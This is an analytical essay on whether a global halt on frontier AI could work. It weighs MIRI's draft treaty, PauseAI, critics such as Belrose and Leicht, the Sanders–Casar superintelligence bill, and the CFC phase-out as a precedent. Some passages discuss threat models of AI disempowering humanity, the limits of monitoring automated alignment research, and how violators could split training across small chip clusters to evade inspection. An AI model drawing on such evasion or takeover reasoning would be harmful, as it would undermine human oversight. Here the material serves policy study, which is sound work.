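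Steps, like repeated tries, may not be independent of one another, and this usually raises the chance that all of them succeed. Suppose a program needs 70 agreements, and each has a 99.9% chance if the president backs the program and a 90.1% chance otherwise. If the president is as likely to back it as not, each agreement still has a 95% chance on average. But the chance of getting all 70 is 47%, compared with 3% if the agreements were independent, because the successes tend to occur together.

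An AI treaty probably looks more like this than like 70 unrelated approvals. Scher and colleagues expect that once the United States and China lead a coalition, nearly all other states will join, some of them reluctantly. If they are right, a critic shouldn't multiply the odds of nearly 200 governments signing. Most of the doubt is about whether two governments will become worried enough at the same time. Trying again would help little if Beijing's refusal reflects a settled judgment of its interests.

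Bowen's reply is less reassuring about keeping the treaty in force than about negotiating it. Governments can reopen stalled negotiations, but on MIRI's own account of the danger, nobody would get a second try after a secret project had built superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last for decades. If a halt has a 99% chance of holding in any given year, independently of other years, it has an 82% chance of lasting 20 years. At 95% a year, the chance is 36%.

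### "Try it anyways"

Some advocates accept that the odds of success are low and argue that people should act regardless. The campaign group PauseAI makes this argument in the last section of *The Feasibility of a Pause*, titled "Decision theory says: try it anyways". The group recommends that readers join even if they think a pause is quite improbable, unless they don't believe in the biggest risks or have a better strategy in mind.

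In terms of the rule, PauseAI relies on a very large B and a small C. Its two exceptions are well chosen: someone who doubts the biggest risks has a smaller B, and someone with a better strategy should spend their time on that. But the argument lacks an exception for people who think a failed campaign would do harm. PauseAI suggests that failure would do some good, since campaigning informs politicians, brings money and people into safety work, and makes moderate proposals look reasonable by comparison. All of that may happen, but critics could answer that a failed campaign might instead discredit the moderates, which PauseAI doesn't discuss.

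The advice is also aimed at someone deciding whether to volunteer. A volunteer gives up some evenings, and the relevant p is the small amount by which one more volunteer raises the chance of a pause. A government that adopts a pause gives up much more, including the benefits of whatever AI it goes without. Joining a campaign could therefore be sensible even if a legislature would be right to reject the policy in its current form, for example because the campaign is likely to improve it.

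Without the exception for better strategies, "try it anyways" would justify pursuing any cause whose promised benefits were large enough. A group that believed an AI ban would lead to permanent tyranny could use the same reasoning to urge people to fight the ban, however unlikely it was to pass.

### A 10% chance of extinction

MIRI's researchers make a more careful argument from the size of the risk. MIRI expects extinction, a forecast that *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) repeats, but its researchers use a figure of 10% to persuade readers who doubt that forecast. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly. They argue that even 10% is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions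 against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

This is a strong argument that the risk deserves an expensive response, but it doesn't show that a particular response would work. Nuclear regulators can require a containment building and have good engineering reasons to expect it to hold, whereas nobody has tested a worldwide halt on AI. Scher and colleagues also use the 10% figure when they discuss whether governments would adopt their agreement, writing that it "should be enough to motivate this." But this is a claim about what governments ought to do, not evidence that they would do it. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, but they acknowledge that the United States and China were not sufficiently concerned in mid-2025.

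Still, a policy that is unlikely to work can be worth pursuing if the stakes are large. Suppose a treaty has a 2% chance of working and would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. Pursuing the treaty would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points on average (0.02 × 5). With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving eight million lives on average, which outweighs the cost of almost any campaign.

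But harm from a failed attempt can easily outweigh the expected benefit. When the chance of success is 2%, failure is 49 times as likely, so a failure that does one forty-ninth as much harm as success does good cancels the whole benefit. In this example, raising the risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 10.1%, would be enough. An advocate who relies on low odds and high stakes therefore has to say much more about what happens if the policy fails than an advocate whose policy will probably work. Scher and colleagues list drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, some added risk of authoritarian rule and the loss of America's technological lead. Most of these would come from putting the agreement into force, and they say less about the damage from an attempt that stops partway.

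### Harm from failure and harm from success

Belrose's 2023 case against a pause concentrates on that halfway outcome. Belrose argued that governments will probably never establish a worldwide pause and that a pause in only some countries would make catastrophe more likely. In Belrose's view, a partial pause would drive research underground or abroad and leave safety researchers testing their ideas on outdated models. It could also cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued through a ten-year pause on software, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power by the end, and developers might then advance too quickly for anyone to notice and correct mistakes.

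To take account of this objection, the rule needs three outcomes instead of two. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no government adopts a pause, which does no harm, a 25% chance of a partial pause, which does 10 points of harm, and a 5% chance of a worldwide pause, which does 100 points of good. If running the campaign takes away another 2 points, the total is 5 − 2.5 − 2, or half a point in favor. If a partial pause does 15 points of harm instead, the total falls to −0.75 and the campaign is no longer worthwhile. Although most failed campaigns in this example change nothing, the verdict depends on the 25% of cases that end in a partial pause.

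If Belrose's fear of tyranny is justified, B would be negative even for a worldwide pause that worked. The policy would then fail the rule at any probability, and answering the feasibility objections would make a bad outcome more likely. A person who holds both objections can consistently be glad that a pause is unlikely.

Some of these predictions are less convincing now than they were in 2023. Belrose worried about confining researchers to models like GPT-4, but a halt in late 2026 would leave them far more capable models to study. Many earlier proposals left out hardware, while the MIRI draft would track chips and restrict research on algorithms. But it wouldn't shut down chip production, so some of the jump could still happen.

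Belrose also assumed that without a pause, AI would improve gradually enough for people to test each generation before building the next. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as having "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If Pachocki is right, a dangerous jump may come with or without a pause, so less of that danger is due to the pause. The worries about careless laboratories abroad and about tyranny don't depend on Belrose's assumption.

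### Rival policies face the same test

A treaty with a 5% chance of working may still be the best option, because every alternative could be worse. Carrying on without a treaty is also a policy, with its own odds and downsides.

The best-known alternative to a long halt is to have AI systems do alignment research, which is research on making AI systems reliably follow human intentions and values. Fortune (2026) describes the hope that AI models designing their successors could also find new ways to keep those successors safe. On this view, a long halt is unnecessary because automated researchers might do decades of work in a few years.

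Like a treaty, this plan needs several things to go right, in this case four. AI systems have to become good at alignment research before they become too dangerous to use for it. They have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable enough to do useful work. People have to be able to tell good results from bad ones, and companies have to wait for those results before building anything more powerful. If each step had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all four happening would be 41%. Those odds are invented too, and Alexander's criticism of Pressman and Wildavsky applies equally to them.

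Checking the results may be the hardest step. Piper argues that people don't have enough attention to monitor all the AI systems that OpenAI and Anthropic hope to use for research, so they would have to rely on AI-written reports about other AI systems' work. The strategic objection also applies, because even if one company handed over its alignment research to AI with great care, a competitor could still rush.

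Scher and colleagues concede that automated alignment research might work if companies had a plan and were much more cautious than they are now. They reject it because early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly or may not be safe to use, and because nobody should be very confident that it will succeed. But they write of their own safeguards that "it's hard to predict how successful they will be", so lack of confidence alone isn't a reason to prefer the treaty. A better argument for the treaty is that if it failed, the world might return to the present race and could still change course, while a failure to align a superintelligent system could be permanent. This is a claim about H, and Belrose's objections are reasons to doubt that the consequences of a failed treaty would be so mild.

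Scher and colleagues, who first published their paper in November 2025, add that AI companies "have not publicly provided detailed plans" for automating alignment research. That still seems true in early December 2026, although companies have published more about parts of the work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on whether language models can help align other models. In August, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures in a model, including deception and sycophancy, by training it further. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

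This is evidence that AI systems can do some useful alignment research. It is weaker evidence about checking the results, because the agents were working on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" and cautions that its tests are only proxies for misbehavior in the real world, and that it didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

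A plan would also have to cover questions such as which research the company will hand over, who will check it and what result would make the company stop. Anthropic's public roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, doesn't cover these. It sets dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but retires the alignment goal in its current form while the company considers which goals would be most effective. In the same roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams working on AI, as soon as early 2027. Parts of the public version are redacted, so a fuller plan may exist inside the company. According to Fortune, OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that target isn't an alignment plan either.

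Outside reviewers have reached similar conclusions about safety planning in general. Euronews (2025) reported that, according to independent analysts, none of eight major AI companies had produced a testable plan for keeping AI under human control. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave none of nine companies more than a D+ for existential safety and gave six an F. The institute isn't neutral, since it has campaigned for a pause, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that seven outside reviewers assigned the grades. The reviewers relied largely on public material, so an unpublished plan would have received little credit.

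A group outside the companies has published more than they have. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. It provides an alignment roadmap and a comparison with other plans, and it lists its assumptions, so readers can dispute them.

The missing company plan should count against automated alignment research just as a missing answer about small data centers counts against a treaty. It lowers p but isn't decisive. The table compares the two policies, again using invented numbers and leaving out the downsides of trying them. Both start from a 10% risk of catastrophe.

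| Policy | Chance of working | Risk removed if it works | Risk added if it fails | Average change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | 5% | 8 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points lower |
| Automated alignment research, mild failure | 40% | 5 points | 2 points | 0.8 points lower |
| Automated alignment research, severe failure | 40% | 5 points | 4 points | 0.4 points higher |

In both rows for automated alignment research, it is eight times as likely to work as the halt. It is the better option if failure adds 2 points of risk, but worse than doing nothing if failure adds 4. Someone who compared only the chances of success would choose it in both cases.

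## How advocates of halting AI have answered objections about enforcement

Advocates who want governments to enforce a halt on AI have to explain what inspectors would look for. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would look mainly for the specialized chips used to train AI. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and developers need thousands of them to train a leading model.

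The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and it limits both the training and the hardware:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training that takes between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Nobody may add more than 10^23 operations of training to a model that already exists.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

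Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on the same scale. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at full speed. At half speed, which MIRI assumes when it estimates training costs, they would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. A company that stayed just under the hardware limit could avoid inspectors, but it would need years to train a banned model.

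It could also link several of these small clusters. The woman in the worked example spent an afternoon looking for a reply to this objection and found none, but the real draft has one in a definition. Article II treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, are joined by fast connections, or have been "networked to perform workloads together" by their owner. It also caps the cluster's total memory, which makes it harder to split training among small groups of chips.

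This closes the loophole in law, but inspectors would still have to find the clusters. If slow connections between sites wasted no computing power, eight clusters of 16 chips each could reach 10^24 operations in six months, with chips worth about $4 million. Slow connections do waste some, so a violator would need more chips, but even several times as many would be cheap for a government.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI describe in most detail how to find chips. They would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Some critics think hunting for old chips is pointless because new ones will soon outnumber them. The MIRI researchers reply that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, since Beijing and Washington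 would each assume the other was hiding chips. If all this is true, the obstacle is smaller, so the objection counts as answered. Only specialists could judge whether intelligence agencies would find enough of the chips.

The draft's rules for inspections are less reassuring. Article III sets up an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, which must approve any "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The council acts by consensus, so unless another article overrides that rule, each country could veto an inspection of its own data centers. The other country would then have to rely on its satellites and spies, which the draft allows.

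MIRI would also restrict research into better algorithms, which inspectors could not detect by counting hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. They would also limit developers who train medium-sized models to an approved list of techniques, so an unfamiliar technique in a permitted project would be a sign that somebody had done banned research.

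### What MIRI concedes and defers

MIRI's researchers concede that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement." They suggest that governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full treaty, which is how arms control has usually developed.

Advocates also concede that, because the treaty would leave existing chips in place, a country that openly broke it might be able to build a superintelligence before anyone could intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose the milder version partly because governments are more likely to accept it. That choice responds to the objection that nobody would sign, but it strengthens the objection that a violator couldn't be stopped in time. Scher and colleagues allow that they may not have struck the best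 balance.

MIRI also concedes that the treaty depends on AI continuing to need large numbers of chips. If researchers found a quite different method that needed far fewer, the agreement "would not be robust to their success". MIRI proposes banning that research too, but chip tracking could not help enforce the ban.

MIRI defers the question of when the halt would end. Scher and colleagues list conditions that governments might set, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, but they leave the details open. That could make a halt less likely to last, because a government that wanted to withdraw could always argue that researchers had met such vague conditions.

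Scher and colleagues defer smaller matters too. They describe their numerical limits as guesses that need more study, and they leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. They point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, also left the details of inspections to later agreements.

MIRI writes that an earlier treaty shows governments can adopt and carry out similar measures, but doesn't show that the measures will work against superintelligence. In a footnote, it acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Most people would still call that treaty a partial success. An AI treaty with the same record would have failed completely by MIRI's standard, because MIRI thinks a single superintelligence would be about as dangerous as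 a full-scale nuclear war.

### Leaders who don't believe in the danger

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses the objection that a leader might defect from a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares think critics are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance that AI will bring great wealth and power and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. They accept that such a leader might be reckless enough to go ahead, but argue that the real odds are far worse.

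Yudkowsky and Soares rely on deterrence to stop a leader who never comes to understand the danger. They think even a skeptic would probably not want to test a coalition of leaders in Washington, Beijing, Moscow, Berlin, Tokyo and London who were convinced that they would die if anyone built a superintelligence, and who had made clear that they would defend themselves.

Even if all of this is true, it deals only with a lone holdout. If a skeptic leads one of the great powers, the coalition will lack the member it most needs. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "there is a question of whether world leaders will come to believe these facts." An accurate summary would therefore report that they have answered the objection about an isolated holdout but concede that they can't be sure of persuading the great powers.

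In September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He described AI as a race that America was leading, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He could change his mind, but for now he is an unpersuaded leader, a case the deterrence argument doesn't cover.

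The site's two nuclear examples are also weaker than they look. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die. But they also argue that merely building a superintelligence would kill everyone, so it matters more that North Korea built its weapons despite heavy pressure. They also cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat to bomb data centers in a nuclear-armed country would be harder to believe, although Yudkowsky and Soares say that even war could be justified.

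Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues against a pause in *Press Play To Continue*. He doubts that anyone could stop even the smaller holdouts. He thinks the United States has too little influence over its allies, and too little leverage over China, to push an international institution through quickly. He doesn't expect American advice or threats to prevent every defection, and he thinks one country that stayed out could attract the world's AI investment. But his argument is about American pressure, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that China would apply pressure too.

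### Whether one country could stop alone

Advocates disagree about whether a halt requires other countries to take part. PauseAI claims on its feasibility page that a ban in the United States alone, "and even just in California", would pause the development of the most advanced models. It says China and the rest of the world "seem pretty far behind", so it wouldn't matter much if they joined a treaty somewhat later. MIRI expects an American pause to gain only about six months, and thinks even a joint American and Chinese halt would gain only perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

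A summary of what "advocates" say about China would have to choose between PauseAI's and MIRI's replies or blend them into something neither group believes. Under the answer statuses, PauseAI has answered the objection and MIRI disputes the answer. MIRI's criticism counts as a dispute even though both groups advocate halting AI.

The disagreement depends on the size of America's lead, which changes over time. PauseAI's page has no date, but it describes a United Nations declaration of 2005 as almost 20 years old, so its text probably dates from about 2024. By December 2026, the best openly released models came from Chinese developers and were some months behind the strongest American ones. "Pretty far behind" poorly describes a gap that short, at least for judging how long America could stop without being overtaken. MIRI's estimate of six months has proved much more accurate.

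If the lead is about six months, China would have to join within about six months of an American ban. Scher and colleagues mention that the START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of on-and-off negotiation.

PauseAI's argument about the chip supply chain is stronger. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and PauseAI names the Taiwanese company TSMC as the only manufacturer of those chips. If the Netherlands and Taiwan cooperated, an American ban could slow China as well. PauseAI also lists Nvidia as the only designer of the most advanced chips, but that claim is out of date. MIRI's examples of hardware that inspectors would have to monitor include Google's own chips and the CloudMatrix 384, a system that the Chinese company Huawei builds with its own chips.

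### How fast the limits go out of date

One of MIRI's figures is also out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, a figure they took from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

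Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a second piece of evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had usually guessed.

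Some frontier models of 2026 were therefore trained with less than 100 times the compute that MIRI's draft would permit. The table shows how long algorithmic improvements would take to reduce the compute needed to train a model from 10^26 operations to each of MIRI's two main limits.

| Operations needed fall from 10^26 to | Threefold gain each year | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24, where the ban begins | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
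| 10^22, where monitoring begins | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

At the faster rate, anyone with a modest number of chips could train the equivalent of a 2026 frontier model in the early 2030s, and the treaty wouldn't require them to tell anybody. MIRI wants to restrict research to prevent this. The table shows what would happen if those restrictions failed, or if governments waited several years before adopting a treaty.

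Waiting has already weakened the limits MIRI published in November 2025. After a year of sixfold progress in training efficiency, a developer could use 10^24 operations to train a model that would earlier have taken 6 × 10^24, more than DeepSeek-R1 took. Scher and colleagues expected something like this and warned that models trained at the limit might be much more capable by the time a treaty came into force. The newer evidence strengthens their case for acting soon but weakens their case that these limits would be low enough.

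Tracking chips could still be useful. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a government that controlled chips could slow both training and the search for better algorithms.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Under MIRI's draft, officials don't have to decide whether a system is superintelligent. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count operations. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act instead defines the systems it bans by their abilities.

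*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, gives two tests for superintelligence. A system meets the first if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if developers could easily modify it to do so. It meets the second if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the first test as exceeding human ability and didn't mention matching it. A system that did most office work about as well as a competent employee could meet the summary's version of the test but not Fortune's.

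Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, opposed the proposal the day its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) said that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and that the country certainly needs an AI agency. But he called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to measure what AI systems can do.

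Marcus was reacting to an announcement. The sponsors had not yet released the bill's full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His word "unilateral" is only partly fair. The bill would direct the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to a press release from the same day, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But the ban would bind American companies even if those negotiations failed, which is presumably what worried him.

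Marcus suggested that the sponsors borrow wording from Anthony Aguirre, who would let developers build more powerful systems only once they could show an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had enough control. This would turn a permanent ban into a condition that companies could try to meet. But it wouldn't solve the measurement problem, because somebody would still have to decide how much control was enough. MIRI ran into the same difficulty when it tried to say when a halt should end.

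Casar has acknowledged the objection about other countries. Roll Call reported him as saying that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry." That may well be true, and it is a good argument for mandatory rules over voluntary ones, but it has no bearing on whether China would continue developing AI.

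The sponsors have given better replies elsewhere. Their summary commits the United States to international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, a transcript from a media-clip service, Casar calls for agreements like those of the Cold War. Export controls could slow other countries even if they agree to nothing. The agreements defer the question of enforcement, because the summary doesn't describe their terms or what would happen to the American ban if negotiations failed.

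In March 2026, Sanders introduced an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. Leicht objected that its restrictions on chip exports wouldn't stop supply chains from moving abroad over time or other countries from pooling the chips they already had. Both objections would also apply to the September bill.

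Reason's argument that the bill would ban existing AI draws on the sponsors' own press release, in which they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. Reason adds that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The sponsors have partly answered this. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs. According to the summary, the new agency would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden ability. Such removal is easier to imagine for hacking than for AI research, which draws on the same programming and reasoning skills that make a model useful for other work.

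A bill's scope affects whether it can pass, although scope is not itself a question of feasibility. PauseAI argues that a pause should be easier to win than many earlier regulations because campaigners aren't trying to take away products that people already enjoy. If Reason has read the bill correctly, the Sanders–Casar bill lacks that advantage.

### A slower pace instead of a halt

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes milder measures: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

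This plan avoids some objections to a halt. It needs no agreement about when to start again, and leading developers are less likely to fight it. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. But political opposition remains. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves.

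The objection about China also applies to this rule, though the effect would be slower. If America's lead is six months and Chinese companies don't wait, two delays of 90 days or three of 60 days would use it up. Each delay would use up less of the lead if a company could do other useful work in the meantime. The rule applies only to a "much stronger" model, so somebody would have to measure how much stronger a model was, the same kind of judgment that Marcus thought the Sanders–Casar bill treated too lightly.

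### The replies side by side

The table gives the best reply that advocates of a ban or halt have made to each feasibility objection, with its status in December 2026. Where a reply addresses only part of an objection, each part has its own row.

| Objection | Best reply found | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors couldn't find the chips | Combine sales records, intelligence, electricity monitoring and whistleblowers | Answered | Scher and colleagues |
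| A country could split training among small sites | Treat linked chips as one cluster and cap its memory | Answered | Scher and colleagues |
| Better algorithms will make small clusters dangerous | Restrict research and update the limits | Answered | Scher and colleagues |
| A new method might need hardly any chips | Ban that research too, though the treaty might not survive its success | Conceded | Scher and colleagues |
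| Governments lack the will | Start with smaller steps | Conceded for now | Scher and colleagues |
| Nobody knows when the halt would end | Governments could choose from a list of possible conditions | Deferred | Scher and colleagues |
| A single country will defect | A coalition of great powers would threaten force | Answered but disputed by Leicht | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| The great powers' own leaders won't believe in the danger | They may not, but the argument is easy to follow | Conceded | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
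| China will carry on if only America stops | China is far behind | Answered but disputed by MIRI | PauseAI |
| China will carry on despite the Sanders–Casar bill | Export controls | Answered, though Leicht disputes similar controls | Sanders and Casar |
| China won't agree to a ban of its own | The United States will seek international agreements | Deferred | Sanders and Casar |
| Officials couldn't tell which systems the bill bans | A list of forbidden traits | Answered but disputed by Reason | Reason |

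The table can't serve as a score because the documents are a hand-picked set, all in English, that favors groups that have written a lot. MIRI accounts for half of the rows because its researchers devoted a section of their paper to nine objections. They chose and worded these objections themselves, and people tend to choose objections they can answer. Campaign speeches would contain far fewer replies, and technical papers on verification might contain better ones.

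Further searching could also change individual rows. Casar discussed the bill with Fadel (2026) on NPR in September, in *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, and again on a podcast in November. Anyone claiming that the sponsors never explained what would happen if China refused would first have to listen to both.

### Whether critics answer the replies

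The same statuses apply to how critics of a halt handle replies to their arguments. Leicht's essay is a good test because a supporter of a pause published a section-by-section rebuttal, and Leicht then responded.

Leicht argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks AI development is in a lucky position because progress depends on huge data centers that governments can see, several private companies lead it, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He compares a pause to reshuffling the deck, and says "I like our hand". He also expects campaigners to get the wrong pause. Because a treaty is the hardest and slowest part of the plan, he expects a coalition worried about jobs, the environment and big tech to pass a domestic ban before an election and leave the treaty for later, which would push research abroad.

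The supporter objected that a pause buys time to improve the situation without resetting it. Leicht accepted that his essay hadn't developed this point well and offered a new argument. He said a pause would damage investment so much that the industry might never resume in its present form, and determined developers would look for methods that didn't need large data centers. This addresses the objection, and it is close to MIRI's own concession about methods that need few chips.

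On the domestic ban, the supporter predicted that US national security officials would resist stopping alone, and that the president would either veto the bill or negotiate an international pause. Leicht replied that this outcome requires a movement strong enough to get a pause through Congress but too weak to stop officials from delaying it. The supporter thought Leicht's scenario was just as narrow, since it requires campaigners to have enough influence to do harm but not enough to shape the law. Each side has responded to the other's reasoning, so the objection has been answered, though the answer is disputed.

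The supporter also asked what people who prefer milder policies would do if they later became convinced that only a worldwide pause would be enough. Leicht proposes starting with transparency, then independent audits, then targeted rules to fix the problems the audits find. This defers the question, because he doesn't say in the essay what the rules would be if an audit found a system too dangerous to build. He didn't answer the question in his response either, but he had said at the start that he would be selective, so his silence is only weak evidence that he has no answer.

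Leicht writes that he has "seen no serious suggestion" for bringing countries with such different views of AI into line, though MIRI had published its staged plan months earlier, along with immediate steps for different actors. He may not think the plan is serious, but he doesn't mention it. Instead, he says that the safety literature in general offers some technically sound ideas but very little political strategy.

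Leicht's prediction about a domestic ban has more support. PauseAI describes a ban in America alone, the outcome he fears, as good enough to start with. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced about six months after his essay would impose the domestic ban immediately and leave the international agreements to be negotiated later.

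## How feasibility objections to earlier campaigns turned out

The United States once banned a product at home before there was an international agreement, which is the order Leicht fears for AI. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1978 American regulators banned all non-essential uses of CFCs in spray cans. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden did the same, but the rest of Europe kept using them, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). An international treaty followed nine years after the American ban.

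Nobody can yet check whether the replies from advocates of an AI halt would work, but older campaigns have had time to succeed or fail. In each of the four below, critics raised a feasibility objection that advocates had not fully answered.

### Substitutes for CFCs

By the mid-1980s the debate had moved on to refrigeration, air conditioning, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. Industry's main objection was that no adequate substitutes existed.

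DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, summarizes its findings in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). Several chemicals were possible in principle, but all had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and needed ten years of research. When the threat of wider regulation faded around 1980, DuPont and its competitors stopped that research within a year. Substitutes were therefore unavailable partly because wider regulation had not been passed.

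In a 1986 position statement, DuPont wrote that neither the market nor regulators had given companies a reason to bring CFC substitutes to market. It thought companies could introduce them in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

Advocates based their reply on that estimate. Parson credits environmental campaigners and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with getting people to understand the message as "several years and a higher price", when in 1979 it had sounded like "too hard". In 1987 an EPA team of experts from five countries identified substitutes that it expected to cost three to five times as much as CFCs.

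Other officials were unconvinced. The Commerce Department's questions for a March 1987 policy meeting are in a Reagan Library folder, *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (2024). The department complained that the EPA's whole regulation rested "precariously" on a "mysterious substance" called 134a, which an unnamed company was supposed to supply. It saw little prospect of persuading other countries to join a treaty, and it thought that identifying imported goods with parts containing CFCs "borders on the impossible". Under the answer statuses, the EPA had answered the objection about substitutes, but the Commerce Department disputed the answer.

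Six months later, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. That day, a DuPont spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* that production of a substitute was still five to seven years away. In March 1988, the company committed to a complete phase-out, although 134a still faced at least five years of safety tests. Another promising substitute had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. That August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that nobody had found a replacement as efficient or durable as CFCs.

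Parson mainly argues that the crucial advances came after governments had agreed to the cuts, and that the threat of the cuts motivated those advances. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasize that producers had already identified alternative chemicals by the early 1980s, and that DuPont expected to earn more from selling them than from CFCs, which had become barely profitable. The two accounts are compatible because chemists knew which molecules to try but not which were safe, and customers wouldn't pay extra for substitutes while CFCs were cheap and legal.

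Most users turned out not to need the kind of substitute the argument had been about. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. By 2017, Andersen and colleagues report, countries had phased out 99% of the substances the treaty controls. Only 15% of the former uses had moved to related chemicals such as 134a. In the other 85%, companies had adopted different technology, contained the gases better or done without the product.

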